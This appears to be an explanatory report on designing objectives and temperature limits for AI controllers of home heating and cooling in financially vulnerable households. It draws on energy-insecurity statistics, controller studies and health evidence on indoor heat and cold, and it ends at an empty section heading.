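# Specifying objectives for AI that controls home energy in financially vulnerable households

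## The systems, the households and an example house

Home energy control uses software to run the heating, cooling and larger appliances of a house. The most familiar example is the smart thermostat, which measures the indoor temperature, switches the air conditioner or furnace on and off and, in newer models, shifts some of the running time to hours when electricity is cheap. Power companies use related software that can turn down thousands of air conditioners on a hot afternoon. It can also calculate each home's bill, track unpaid bills and select accounts for disconnection, which means cutting off a home's supply for non-payment.

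Much of this is old. *A New Definition of Demand Response in the Distributed Energy Resource Era* (Mathieu, Verbič and colleagues, 2024) traces time-of-day electricity prices to New York in the 1890s and the remote switching of customers' equipment to the 1940s. Newer systems differ mainly in how much they decide without a person, such as when to cool a home, which homes to call on to reduce demand, and which debtors to pursue.

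To do that, the software needs an objective, which defines a good result by setting the quantity to minimise or maximise and the limits to respect. A badly chosen objective means a stuffy evening or a few wasted dollars in a well-off household, but it can leave a household that already skips meals to pay the power company with a dangerously hot bedroom or a debt it cannot clear. Designers therefore have to decide what to write into the objective when the people in the house are short of money, and that decision depends largely on which system they are building and for whom.

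### Three kinds of system

A thermostat that optimises one home is the simplest case. Google (with its Nest models), ecobee and other companies make these devices. The household usually buys the thermostat, sometimes with a partial refund from a utility, but in rented housing the landlord may buy it while the tenant pays the electricity bill. The thermostat runs a controller, which is any software that sets heating, cooling or appliance use in a home. The controller has few inputs: the indoor temperature, the weather forecast, often whether anyone is at home, and the tariff if somebody has entered it. By default it is set up for what the manufacturer assumes is a typical buyer, who wants to be comfortable and to pay somewhat less than before. The manufacturer also decides how much comfort the controller may give up for a given saving. The resident may see only a temperature and perhaps a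 slider.

An aggregator is a company or utility that pools small reductions in electricity use from many homes and sells them to the grid. The pool is often called a virtual power plant. When the grid operator expects a shortage, the aggregator's software chooses homes and changes their thermostat settings, for example by raising them two degrees for three hours. This is called a demand-response event. A resident can normally cancel the change, which is called an override. Afterwards the aggregator estimates how much electricity each home would have used without the event, subtracts what it actually used to get the reduction, and passes part of the revenue to the households as a payment or bill credit. A utility or a wholesale electricity market pays for the reduction, so by default the software serves the buyer.

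Official definitions of demand response have a similar emphasis. Mathieu and colleagues, who are power engineers, compared 16 definitions from agencies and grid operators in the United States, Europe and Australia. Most justify demand response by grid reliability or lower costs, and only four mention the environment. They remark that most of the definitions centre on the needs of the utility and the network, and they single out the one from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, for its attention to consumers and their comfort. Their own definition leaves out motives and covers any change in electricity use or production that equipment on the customer's side of the meter makes "voluntarily, actively, and temporarily" in response to a signal such as a command or a price. The word "voluntarily" excludes rolling blackouts. But an aggregator could meet this definition without anyone having considered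 how the reduction affected the people indoors.

A utility builds the software that handles tariffs, debt and disconnection, or buys it from a software firm, and recovers the expense through customers' rates. One part applies the tariff. Besides a flat price per unit, the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Utility Policies and Practices to Alleviate US Energy Insecurity* lists inclining block rates, which charge more per unit as use grows; time-of-use rates, which are higher at set peak hours; discounts for low-income customers; and plans that tie the bill to a percentage of income. Some utilities also offer a dynamic price, which follows the wholesale market or the state of the grid from hour to hour. Another part records arrears (unpaid bills that are past due), offers instalment plans, sends warning notices and lists homes for disconnection.

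A utility's billing software is designed by default to collect revenue at low cost while complying with the regulator's rules. Privately owned utilities also have shareholders to pay, but city-owned and cooperative utilities still have to cover their costs, and their billing software may look much the same. This software rarely adjusts a thermostat, but it has the greatest power over the home because it sets the price and can cut off the supply.

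All three can act on one house in a single afternoon. The utility's tariff makes electricity expensive at four o'clock, the thermostat responds by letting the rooms warm, and at five the aggregator asks for two degrees more. A month later, the utility's debt software records that the household could not pay its bill in full. Each step can be reasonable by the measure its designers chose, but nobody is responsible for their combined effect.

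### Objectives, weights and limits

A common objective for a thermostat adds up two things over the hours of a day:

total = (price × electricity used) + weight × (degree-hours outside the comfort band)

The comfort band is the range of indoor temperatures, such as 22 to 25 °C, in which the objective includes no penalty for discomfort. A degree-hour is one hour at one degree beyond a stated temperature, so three hours at 27 °C add up to six degree-hours above that band. The weight converts degree-hours into money so that the software can add them to the bill. With a weight of 10 cents per degree-hour, the controller lets the room go one degree past the band for an hour whenever doing so saves more than 10 cents.

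The weight sets how much discomfort a dollar is worth. No measurement of the house can determine the right value, so someone has to decide how to set it. A manufacturer can choose one number for every customer or have the software estimate it from how residents adjust the thermostat, but those adjustments are a poor guide when residents are holding back to save money.

A hard limit, such as a maximum indoor temperature, is a condition that the controller may not trade away, whatever the electricity price. Changing the price moves the point at which a weighted controller gives up comfort, but it does not move a hard limit. The system may still be physically unable to meet the limit, for example when the air conditioner is too small for the day's heat.

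Many thermostats follow fixed schedules and rules. Researchers and the makers of more advanced products mostly use two other methods. One is model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the house. Every few minutes the controller measures the indoor temperature, takes in a forecast of weather and prices, and calculates the sequence of cooling decisions for, say, the next 24 hours that best meets its objective while keeping within the limits. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then measures and plans again, so it can adjust for an open door or a wrong forecast within minutes.

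Designers can write a hard limit directly into this calculation. On a very hot day, though, there may be no plan that satisfies the limit, and the calculation then has no answer, so engineers often replace the limit with a very large penalty. The penalty usually behaves like a hard limit, but it is still a weight that somebody has to set high enough.

In reinforcement learning, the software starts without a plan and learns by trial and error. It tries an action, such as running the air conditioner at three o'clock, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward is typically the total above with its sign reversed, so a lower bill and less discomfort score higher. This method needs no hand-made model of the house, which is useful when every house differs. But some trials will go badly, and a bad trial during a heatwave can leave people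 in a hot home. Developers therefore tend to train the software in simulation first. They also have to enforce any hard limit separately, for instance with a simple program that blocks any action that would breach it, because enough savings can outweigh almost anything else in the reward.

### How common energy insecurity is

Two measures of household energy hardship, energy burden and energy insecurity, identify different homes. Energy burden is the share of income a household spends on energy. By convention, a burden above 6% is high and above 10% is severe. Energy insecurity is a household's inability to adequately meet its energy needs. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What Is Energy Insecurity?* (2026), a fact sheet by the public health researcher Diana Hernández, divides it into an economic side (bills), a physical side (leaky housing, poor equipment, outages) and the strategies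 people use to cope.

Low-income households in the United States spend a median of 8.3% of their income on energy, against 2.9% for all households, according to the *Data Update* (2024) from ACEEE, an energy-efficiency research group. A quarter of low-income households spend more than 15.2%. In Phoenix, a hot and dry city, the low-income median is 7.2%, and a quarter spend more than 15.0%. The US Department of Energy's *What is the LEAD Tool?* gives a lower average of 6% for low-income homes, but it counts every household with up to 80% of the local median income as low-income and divides average cost by average income, which hides the worst cases. ACEEE's data mostly date from 2021, when the average monthly electricity bill was about $121. By 2025 it was roughly $156, according to the *Energy Hardship Project* (2026) from NEADA, the association of state officials who run bill assistance.

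A low burden can also be misleading. A family that leaves the air conditioner off has a small bill and may not appear to be struggling. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Measuring What Matters* makes this point against relying on burden alone. Annual averages also hide the summer months, when a desert home is most expensive to run.

For energy insecurity the best American source is the US Energy Information Administration, or EIA, which runs a national survey of households every few years. It counts a home as energy insecure if in the past year the household had at least one of five experiences:

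- cutting back on food or medicine to pay for energy
- keeping the home at an unhealthy temperature
- receiving a disconnection or delivery-stop notice
- being unable to use the heating
- being unable to use the air conditioning

The last two count only when the cause was a repair the household could not afford or a supply cut for non-payment. (The fact sheet words the second item as people leaving home because of the temperature; it concerns the temperature at which they keep the home.)

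In the preliminary 2024 results, 43.56 million of 132.54 million homes (32.9%) met this test, up from 27.2% in 2020. The Center on Global Energy Policy calls the 2024 level the highest on record and links the rise to inflation and the end of pandemic protections. Most of these households, 32.89 million, had cut back on food or medicine. About 8.16 million had been unable to use their air conditioning at some point in the year.

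| Homes in 2024 | Total (million) | Energy insecure (million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 132.54 | 43.56 | 32.9% |
| Income $15,000–29,999 | 13.42 | 6.90 | 51.4% |
| Hot-dry and mixed-dry climate | 16.28 | 6.75 | 41.5% |
| Householder aged 60 or over | 56.98 | 13.67 | 24.0% |
| Two people | 43.87 | 11.88 | 27.1% |

The EIA's counts do not combine these groups, so they give no rate for older couples on low incomes in the desert. The rate among older householders is low, but many of them have paid-off houses and good pensions, so the 51.4% rate for the low-income band is probably a better guide to a poor retired couple. The rate also rose most in the dry climates, by ten percentage points in four years.

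Other countries use different measures. *Annual Fuel Poverty Statistics in England, 2026 (2025 data)* (2026), from the British energy department, DESNZ, uses the energy a home would need for adequate warmth, light and hot water rather than the actual bill, so households that keep the heating off still count. Its headline measure covers households that live in a home with a poor efficiency rating and fall below the poverty line after housing and energy costs, which was 9.4% of households in 2025. A far larger share, 30.4%, would need more than 10% of their after-housing income for energy. Across the European Union, 9.2% of people could not afford to keep their homes adequately warm in 2024, according to *Inability to keep home adequately warm*, from EPAH, the EU's advisory hub on energy poverty. EPAH cautions that people differ in what they call warm and that some poor households deny having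 a problem. The survey question also covers only cold, so it would miss a home that overheats.

Designers cannot count on public assistance to cover the energy bills that households struggle to pay. *Addressing energy insecurity* (Graff, 2024) found from the 2020 American survey that only 16% of energy-insecure households had received help with a bill that year.

### The example house

The calculations from here on use one invented household. Two retired people live on $24,000 a year in a hot, dry city. They pay a time-of-use rate, and the outdoor temperature is 42 °C.

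| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Heat gain from outdoors | 0.25 kW for each °C of difference between outdoors and indoors |
| Heat capacity | 2.5 kWh for each °C |
| Air conditioner | moves 3 units of heat out for each unit of electricity |
| Price, 16:00 to 20:00 | $0.32 per kWh |
| Price at other times | $0.12 per kWh |

The heat gain measures how fast heat leaks in through walls, windows and gaps. The heat capacity is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, and it determines how quickly the rooms warm up when the air conditioner stops. It has no effect while the temperature stays constant.

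To hold 25 °C, the air conditioner has to remove heat as fast as it enters. It is 17 °C hotter outdoors than indoors, so heat enters at 0.25 × 17 = 4.25 kW. Dividing by 3 gives the electricity needed, about 1.4 kW. Holding the house one degree warmer reduces the heat gain by 0.25 kW and the electricity by a third of that, about 0.083 kW.

The model leaves out sunshine, humidity and heat from appliances. All three make an air conditioner work harder, so 1.4 kW is somewhat low for a sunny afternoon, though humidity matters less in a dry city. These omissions affect the saving per degree less, because sunshine and a running refrigerator add about the same heat whether the thermostat is set to 25 or 26 °C.

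## What the usual objective does in a poor household

Most research controllers for homes still use the weighted sum described earlier, but they differ in the comfort band, the units and how they combine rooms. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 reinforcement-learning studies that found 68 different reward structures, with weights researchers had chosen by trial and error. For a household that struggles with its bills, those weights can decide whether the air conditioner runs at all.

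### The objective in recent papers

Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, use a typical version. They trained two learning algorithms on a simulated residential site in Ben Guerir, Morocco, with eight separately controlled zones. With the signs reversed, so that lower is better, their reward for each ten-minute step is

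ω × scaled power + (1 − ω) × scaled degrees outside 20–26 °C, added over the eight zones

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much energy counts against comfort. One algorithm cut annual energy use by 27.6% compared with a simple rule-based controller, but at least one zone was outside the band 37.8% of the time. The other saved only 2.4% and brought that share down to 15.4%. The rule-based controller was out of the band 46.6% of the time, so it was not hard to beat. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty and the same 20–26 °C band to the server rooms of a data centre.

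Other versions of the objective include the price of electricity. In the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), the representative reward is the power drawn times the tariff at that hour, plus a weighted comfort violation. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) adds euros of electricity, degree-hours of discomfort and euros of wear on a heat pump's compressor, all with a weight of 1, which values a degree-hour of discomfort at €1.

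Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a dollar version in an occupied house in Indiana during winter. Their objective for a day is

$0.80 × highest power in kW + $0.15 × kWh used + weight × degree-hours away from the target temperature

The model predictive controller reset its weight every 12 hours. It searched for the lowest weight that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%, then multiplied the result by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. The learning controller used a fixed $3 per degree-hour. Each ran for about a month. Compared with an ordinary thermostat schedule, the predictive controller saved 18.1% of heating energy and the learning controller saved 20.9%, with wide margins of error. The occupants' preferred temperature averaged 19.5 °C, but the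 house averaged 19.1 °C under the predictive controller and 18.3 °C under the learning controller. The occupants complained of discomfort three times under the learning controller. When the researchers removed the effect of the cooler rooms, the savings fell to 11.3% for the predictive controller and 8.0% for the learning controller, so much of the learning controller's savings probably came from keeping the house colder.

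Some papers replace the band with a model of how warm people feel. The best known is predicted mean vote, or PMV, which Povl Ole Fanger published in 1970. It combines air temperature, the warmth of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity into the average vote a group of people would give on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), where 0 is neutral. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, put it into a reward for five simulated homes:

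0.60 × energy score + 0.20 × (1 − |PMV| / 3) + 0.20 × grid score

Going from neutral to the hot end of the scale therefore adds a penalty of 0.2 points. PMV does have an advantage over a band, because it includes air movement. In *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning* (2024), a controller with PMV in its reward learned to blow air faster and cool the rooms less, which might suit people who can afford a fan but not much air conditioning.

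Most of the inputs to PMV are unknown in a home. Zaregarizi and Yavari assume one level of activity and one set of clothing per season. Their simulator also does not report indoor temperature, so they use outdoor temperature instead, which makes the comfort score the same whether or not the controller cools the rooms. They found that the PMV reward raised electricity costs 15% above those of a rule-based controller, compared with 11% for an ordinary setpoint penalty, but this result is little evidence about comfort. Sumayli and Anubi (2025), in *Integration of Multi-Mode Preference into Home Energy Management System*, consider PMV better suited to offices than to homes, where people's temperature preferences vary more.

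None of these objectives has a term for income, age or illness. Ziadi and colleagues give their controllers 84 measurements at each step, including the number of people in each zone, but nothing about who those people are. PMV accounts for occupants' clothing and activity but not their health.

### The price at which cooling stops

Suppose the example house has a controller with a linear penalty above 26 °C. Each extra degree indoors saves the 0.083 kW worked out earlier. Over an hour that is worth 0.083 times the price, while the added discomfort costs whatever the weight is. With a steady price and steady weather, the controller holds 26 °C only if

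weight > 0.083 × price per kWh

| Price per kWh | Weight needed, example house | Weight needed, house that leaks heat twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| $0.12 | 1.0 cent | 2.0 cents |
| $0.32 | 2.7 cents | 5.3 cents |
| $0.60 | 5.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| $9.00 | 75 cents | 150 cents |

If the weight on the penalty is too low, the controller does best by leaving the air conditioner off. The saving and the penalty both rise linearly with indoor temperature, so if letting the rooms reach 27 °C is a net gain, each further degree adds the same gain. With 42 °C outside, the example house would warm from 26 °C to 27.5 °C in one hour, 31.3 °C in four and 36.1 °C in ten.

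With a weight of 5 cents, this happens once the price passes about $0.60 per kWh. The couple's tariff never gets that high, but a dynamic price can. Wholesale electricity in Texas reached $9 per kWh in February 2021.

The calculation above assumes a constant price. Under a time-of-use rate, the controller can also postpone cooling until electricity is cheaper, so it takes a higher discomfort weight to keep the air conditioner on. Suppose the house is at 26 °C when the peak starts at four o'clock. Holding that temperature until eight takes 5.3 kWh and costs $1.71. With the air conditioner off, the house reaches 31.3 °C by eight and accumulates 11.3 degree-hours of discomfort, which come to 56 cents at a weight of 5 cents per degree-hour. Cooling the house back down at the cheaper rate costs another 53 cents, for a total of $1.09. The controller therefore switches off for the entire peak, even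 though the weight is nearly twice the 2.7 cents needed at a constant price.

These figures assume the house cools down again at once. An air conditioner that removes 10 kW of heat would need about two hours, which adds about 25 cents of discomfort and does not change the decision. A controller that plans ahead might also cool the rooms to 22 °C before four o'clock. They would then reach about 28.6 °C by eight, which is much better than 31.3 °C but still well above the limit.

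Liebeskind and colleagues found a similar cliff in winter. They simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and tried twelve weights. At the lowest weights the cheapest plan was not to heat at all, and the house built up 2,390 degree-hours outside the band in two weeks, an average of about seven degrees at every hour. An ordinary thermostat left 59. Their predictive controller began to heat somewhere between a weight of 0.07 and 0.11, so a modest change in one number separated a heated house from an unheated one. (Their weights apply to a scaled measure of energy and do not convert directly into cents.)

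In the example house, the threshold is also proportional to how fast heat leaks in, and it rises as the air conditioner gets less efficient. Poor households are more likely to have leaky walls and old equipment, so a manufacturer that tests its weight in better houses may set it too low for these homes.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues measured this effect in simulated commercial buildings in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026). They call the threshold the shadow price, meaning the added cost of tightening the requirement slightly. On 48 buildings not used in training, the weight that had worked best across 30 training scenarios did 3.9% worse than a hard limit, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. With a weight one-tenth as large, the controller cut the training buildings' energy and carbon score by 44% but raised the comfort loss more than 800-fold.

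### What the sum leaves out

Even with a high enough weight, the sum ignores things that matter to people who have little money or poor health.

The cheapest temperature inside the band is always the warm edge in summer and the cold edge in winter. *Quantitative analysis of cost savings and occupants’ preferences* notes that earlier cost-minimising controllers kept homes near the limit for long periods. It warns that frustrated residents may choose more extreme settings than they need or turn the controls off for good. Its own objective gives a higher reward for a preferred range inside the acceptable one, which in simulation added eight hours in the preferred range and raised the cost by 1.77%. In the example house, cooling to 26 °C instead of 24 °C saves about 60 cents a day if the air conditioner runs around the clock. The couple might well choose that, but the controller makes the choice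 for them and records no discomfort.

Adding up degree-hours also treats one long exposure like many short ones. Six hours at 32 °C and 36 hours at 27 °C both come to 36 degree-hours above 26 °C, so the objective penalizes them equally, although the danger to an older person may be very different. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) lets the resident set an allowance of degree-hours instead of a weight. The controller widens the temperature bounds when there is allowance left and tightens them when the allowance has been exceeded. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, discomfort stayed close to the allowance or below it. An allowance is easier to understand than a weight, but an average can still hide a bad night. The paper's strictest setting, 0.005 degree-hours per quarter of an hour, adds up to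 about 14 degree-hours a month. That could be 14 scattered hours at one degree over, or one evening nearly five degrees over. Shi and Jones limit how far the controller may deliberately widen the bounds, which helps, but the limit does not cover weather too extreme for the equipment to handle.

Many objectives count discomfort only when the house seems occupied. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studied an office benchmark whose comfort term is zero whenever a zone is unoccupied, whatever the temperature. This did no harm in their test, a mild day in California when the cheapest settings kept the offices comfortable anyway. Liebeskind and colleagues used wider comfort bands for an empty house, and in some runs the temperature could fall to 12.5 °C without penalty. Their simulated family leaves at about seven on weekdays and returns around eight in the evening. That schedule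 is a bad fit for a retired couple, and a motion sensor may not do much better, since it can miss somebody who is asleep or ill in bed.

Averaging discomfort hides the worst room or home. The energy-saving controller in Ziadi and colleagues' simulation left a typical zone with 4,513 degree-hours outside the comfort band over the year, but one zone had 10,713. That zone had eight occupants in 16 m², the most crowded on the site, yet the reward counted each degree outside the band the same there as in a zone with three people. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, average the violation over the rooms of a house near Madrid. They also reduce the energy term when average discomfort rises, to give comfort priority. Even so, one bedroom in their winter simulation fell up to 2 °C below its limit while the rest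 of the house stayed close to the band. The installed controller produced only minor violations, though the test ran for less than two weeks around the start of April. An aggregator that averages over thousands of homes has the same problem.

Finally, the sum gives a dollar the same weight in every household. Switching off through the peak saves about $1.18 a day, as calculated above, which is 1.8% of the couple's daily income but 0.3% for a household on $150,000. Counting the couple's dollars more heavily seems a fair correction, but it makes their home hotter, because raising the weight on the bill has the same effect as lowering the weight on comfort.

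Letting residents choose can have the same result. Sumayli and Anubi offer a mode that saves more by widening the temperature range from 1 °C to 2 °C either side of the setpoint, and people who need the money have the strongest reason to pick it. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) simulates a resident who cares only about cost. This may be a useful test case for the software, but it is a poor model of someone who keeps the heating low to be able to pay the rent.

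### The case for the weighted sum

One advantage of the weighted sum is that it always produces an answer, which a hard limit may not. Some of Liebeskind and colleagues' simulated weeks began outside the comfort band, so they had to write even their hard limit as a very large weight. The weight is also easy to adjust because it is a single number, and it affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. At their largest ordinary weight, predictive control and two kinds of reinforcement learning used energy within 2% of each other, while switching to the hard limit raised energy use by 7 to 33%.

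Sometimes the comfort limit is not worth what it costs. When Chen and colleagues rescored their results with a very low value on comfort, a soft penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%. Healthy people with money are often in this position. They may not care much about an hour at 27 °C, and if they do, they can press a button and pay for the cooling.

Ordinary prices do not require a large weight. The €1 used by Ahmed and colleagues is far above anything in the table except the $9 row. At 15 cents per kWh, the price in the Indiana test, the example house would need a weight of only about 1.3 cents. But the learning controller in that test had a weight of $3 and still kept the house more than a degree below what the occupants wanted. Mulayim and colleagues explain that the $3 only guided gradual updates to another set of cost parameters inside the controller and did not directly enter its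 hourly plans. So a designer cannot assume from the written objective alone that the limit will hold.

### Steeper penalties

The usual repair is to make the penalty grow faster than the temperature, most often by squaring the degrees above the limit. Shi and Jones include a squared penalty in their standard predictive controller. In the example house this removes the cliff. The controller lets the rooms warm until the next bit of discomfort costs as much as it saves, which happens at

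degrees above 26 °C = 0.083 × price ÷ (2 × weight)

With a weight of 5 cents per squared degree per hour, the rooms settle at 26.3 °C when the price is $0.32 and at 26.5 °C when it is $0.60. This is much better than a controller that switches off, but at $9 the rooms settle at 33.5 °C. Keeping the excess to one degree at that price would require a weight of 37.5 cents. Squaring also doesn't address duration, since the penalty still adds up hour by hour. Shi and Jones point out that the discomfort a given weight produces varies with the weather and the building, so the designer still has to tune the weight.

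Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian research agency, vary the weights with the outdoor temperature. This could make the controller protect the household more in a heatwave, but a high enough price would still outweigh that added protection.

A very steep linear penalty works better if the designer knows the highest price and the leakiest house the controller will face. Chen and colleagues conclude that a weight is safe in unfamiliar buildings only if it is well above every shadow price, and at that weight the controller behaves just as it would under a hard limit. But a weight a little above 75 cents would keep the example house at 26 °C through a price of $9 per kWh. That would cost the household $12 an hour, and the objective does not take into account that the couple live on about $66 a day.

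## Setting temperature and equipment limits from health evidence

A hard temperature limit prevents the AI from switching off the air conditioner when electricity is expensive, but someone still has to choose the temperature. Health research narrows the range but doesn't establish a single number. Much of it was done on healthy volunteers, or in places far cooler than the retired couple's desert city.

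### How heat and cold injure people indoors

The body gets rid of heat by sweating and by widening blood vessels to send more blood to the skin. The wider vessels lower blood pressure and sweating draws fluid from the blood, so the heart beats faster. *Impacts of indoor high temperature on cardiovascular health among community-dwelling adults* (Liao, Ray-Bennett and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can leave the heart muscle short of oxygen in a person with heart disease. Humid air slows the evaporation of sweat, so the same temperature does more harm. Heat stroke comes at the end of this process, but heart attacks and kidney injuries can happen earlier, according to Health Canada's *Guidance on upper indoor temperature limits* (2026).

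Cold narrows blood vessels in the skin, which raises blood pressure, and cold air inflames the lungs. The World Health Organization's *Housing and Health Guidelines* (WHO, 2018) cite a British study in which blood pressure was 0.5 mmHg lower for each extra degree of indoor temperature. In a Scottish study, people in homes below 16 °C had almost five times the odds of high blood pressure.

Older people sweat less and notice heat later. They often don't report symptoms even when their bodies are under more strain, so an override button protects them less than it protects a younger person. Some medicines add to the risk by reducing sweating, slowing the heart or causing fluid loss. Henderson (2026), in *Five years after the 2021 heat dome*, reports that antiepileptic and anti-Parkinson drugs carried the highest risks in a deadly Canadian heatwave. The evidence on psychiatric drugs is mixed.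 *Recognizing and Mitigating the Effects of Medication on Heat-Related Illness*, a review, lists one study that found no link between these drugs and heat illness among people with mental illness, whose risk was 40–60% higher regardless of medication. Disability can also add to the risk, since a spinal cord injury can stop sweating below the injury, and someone who cannot get out of bed unaided cannot fetch water or open a window.

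### Who dies at home

In late June 2021, temperatures in British Columbia passed 40 °C and the nights stayed hot. BC Coroners Service (2022) counted 619 heat-related deaths, 98% of them indoors. Two-thirds of the dead were 70 or older, 56% lived alone, and most lacked adequate cooling. Henderson compared people who died with similar people who survived and found that the biggest risk factors were schizophrenia and poverty.

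Air conditioning is much more common in the desert, so deaths there follow a different pattern. *Who Can Avoid the Heat?* reports that about 95% of homes in greater Phoenix have it, yet about a quarter of heat deaths happen indoors in uncooled spaces. The Arizona Republic's *Broken AC is killing Arizonans in their homes* (2025) counted at least 270 people in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, who had died at home since 2020 when their cooling failed or was off. Most had a broken air conditioner. InMaricopa's *5 Maricopa residents have died from heat-related causes this summer* describes 19 indoor deaths that the medical examiner in neighbouring Pinal County reviewed in one year. The cooling was broken or inadequate in 11 of those homes. In the other eight it worked, but someone had turned it off, for reasons the examiner did not give. A temperature limit in the software could have helped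 only in those eight homes. The other 11 needed a repair, or at least someone who knew that the house was heating up.

Disconnecting a household for non-payment creates the same hazard as a power cut, because the home loses its cooling. Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues (2024), in *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, studied a typhoon that cut electricity in 46 of 136 districts around Tokyo in September 2019. In the first three days, ambulance trips for heat illness doubled relative to unaffected districts, and deaths from all causes rose by 11%. The rise in deaths is harder to attribute to heat, because hot weather was no more deadly in places that had lost a fifth of their electricity than in places that had lost none, and the storm may have killed people in other ways.

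### The evidence behind the numbers

WHO recommends keeping homes at 18 °C or warmer in cold weather for the general population, and says that older people and those with chronic illness may need higher temperatures. It also concedes that the evidence cannot establish the exact temperature at which harm begins. In *How Cold Is Too Cold?*, Ade (2022) argues from this that governments are enforcing an unsupported number and causing vulnerable people needless distress. WHO and Ade can both be right, because WHO has high certainty that warming a cold house improves health but much less certainty about how warm it needs to be.

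The evidence on heat is weaker. In 2018 WHO could not say firmly whether living above 24 °C was worse for health than living below it. The most useful experiment since then is in *Effects of Daylong Exposure to Indoor Overheating on Thermal and Cardiovascular Strain* (Meade, Akerman and colleagues, 2024). Sixteen people aged 66 to 78 spent eight hours in a laboratory at each of 22, 26, 31 and 36 °C, in random order and at 45% humidity. The results at 26 °C differed little from those at 22 °C. At 31 °C, systolic blood pressure was 26 mmHg lower than at 22 °C and heart rate was nine beats a minute higher. At 36 °C the differences were 29 mmHg and 13 beats a minute.

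Health Canada relied heavily on this trial when it recommended a maximum of 26 °C, day and night, for people aged 60 or over. It says health effects escalate dramatically at 31 °C. But the researchers tested no temperature between 26 and 31 °C, so the danger could begin anywhere in that gap. The volunteers were active, had no diagnosed illness and took no medicines that impair cooling, so a frail person may need a lower limit. They also came from the Ottawa area, and people who live in a desert may tolerate more heat. WHO reports that deaths begin to rise at an average outdoor temperature of 29.4 °C in Mediterranean cities but at 23.3 °C in northern continental ones.

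Studies of people in their own homes show roughly how the effects of heat exposure accumulate. In *Influence of Indoor Temperature Exposure on Emergency Department Visits*, Jung, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the insurance records of 231,282 people over 65 in Taiwan. Emergency visits for respiratory infections rose significantly on summer days with more than 69 degree-hours above 27 °C, equivalent to averaging almost 30 °C over 24 hours. Above 31 °C, a single degree-hour was enough for a significant rise. A related Taiwanese study found 14.5% more cardiovascular emergency visits past 62 degree-hours above 27 °C, but two New York studies of emergency calls found no significant effect, according to Liao and colleagues. The Taiwanese team estimated indoor temperatures with a model built from 30 homes and assumed that everyone stayed in all day, so the thresholds are approximate. Liao and colleagues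 found no studies linking indoor heat to cardiovascular deaths.

Night temperatures matter because the body recovers during sleep. *Effects of Heatwaves and Tropical Nights on Sleep* reports that 50 older adults in Boston slept best at 20 to 25 °C and got about an hour less sleep at 30 °C than at 22 °C. Liao and colleagues report that heart rates rose with bedroom temperature among 47 older people monitored for a summer in Queensland. Neither study shows whether a cool night makes up for a hot day. A trial registration copied by Syfrah describes a direct test, in which some volunteers spend three days at a constant 26 °C and others have 34 °C days with 26 °C nights.

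### A specification for the example house

A designer has to turn this into numbers before the research is complete. One reasonable set is below.

| Household | Highest by day | Highest in the bedroom at night | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults under 60 | 28 °C | 26 °C | 18 °C |
| Anyone aged 60 or over | 26 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |
| Frailty, heart or lung disease, or medicines that impair cooling | 25 °C | 24 °C | 21 °C |

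Only the 18 °C figure and the 26 °C daytime figure for older people come directly from current guidance. The 28 °C figure is the top of the range that health agencies recommend for vulnerable people. The higher winter minimums follow WHO's 1987 advice, described by Ade, of 20 to 21 °C for rooms used by older people. The other figures are judgements, and a doctor or nurse who knows the person should be able to change them. The controller needs only the resulting temperatures, so it does not have to store anyone's diagnosis.

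These limits bind the controller, the electricity price and the aggregator. They do not bind the residents, who can still choose a warmer room.

The specification also needs a cap on degree-hours above the limit, for days when the house exceeds it anyway. Twelve degree-hours in any 24 hours would be cautious, since that equals half a day at one degree over. The cap cannot replace a maximum temperature. Switching off the example house's air conditioner for the whole evening peak adds 11.3 degree-hours, just under the cap, but leaves the rooms at 31.3 °C. A second, absolute ceiling of 31 °C would rule this out. The cap is still needed because a house could stay at 27 °C for days without reaching the ceiling.

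Humidity is harder to include. Health Canada made no correction because it found too little evidence. One option is the Canadian humidex, which combines heat and moisture:

humidex = temperature + 5/9 × (vapour pressure in hectopascals − 10)

The humidex is about 29 at 26 °C and 45% humidity, the conditions in the Ottawa trial. A Slovenian study that Health Canada cites also recommended staying below 29 to prevent symptoms. At 60% humidity, a humidex of 29 corresponds to a little over 24 °C, so the limit should drop by almost two degrees. At 20% humidity, it corresponds to nearly 30 °C, but the controller should use humidity only to lower the limit. The humidex is mainly a comfort scale, and nobody has shown that dry air makes 30 °C safe for a frail person.

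Older people tolerate heat best when sitting still in light clothes. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found that even minimal activity reduced the range of heat and humidity in which they could keep a stable body temperature. The temperature limit also has to apply in the room the person is using. Liao and colleagues cite a study of 268 homes in Leicester, England, in which bedrooms and living rooms differed by up to 4 °C. A hallway thermostat reading of 26 °C is a poor guide to the temperature in a west-facing bedroom, so the bedroom needs its own sensor.

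### Ways to enforce a limit

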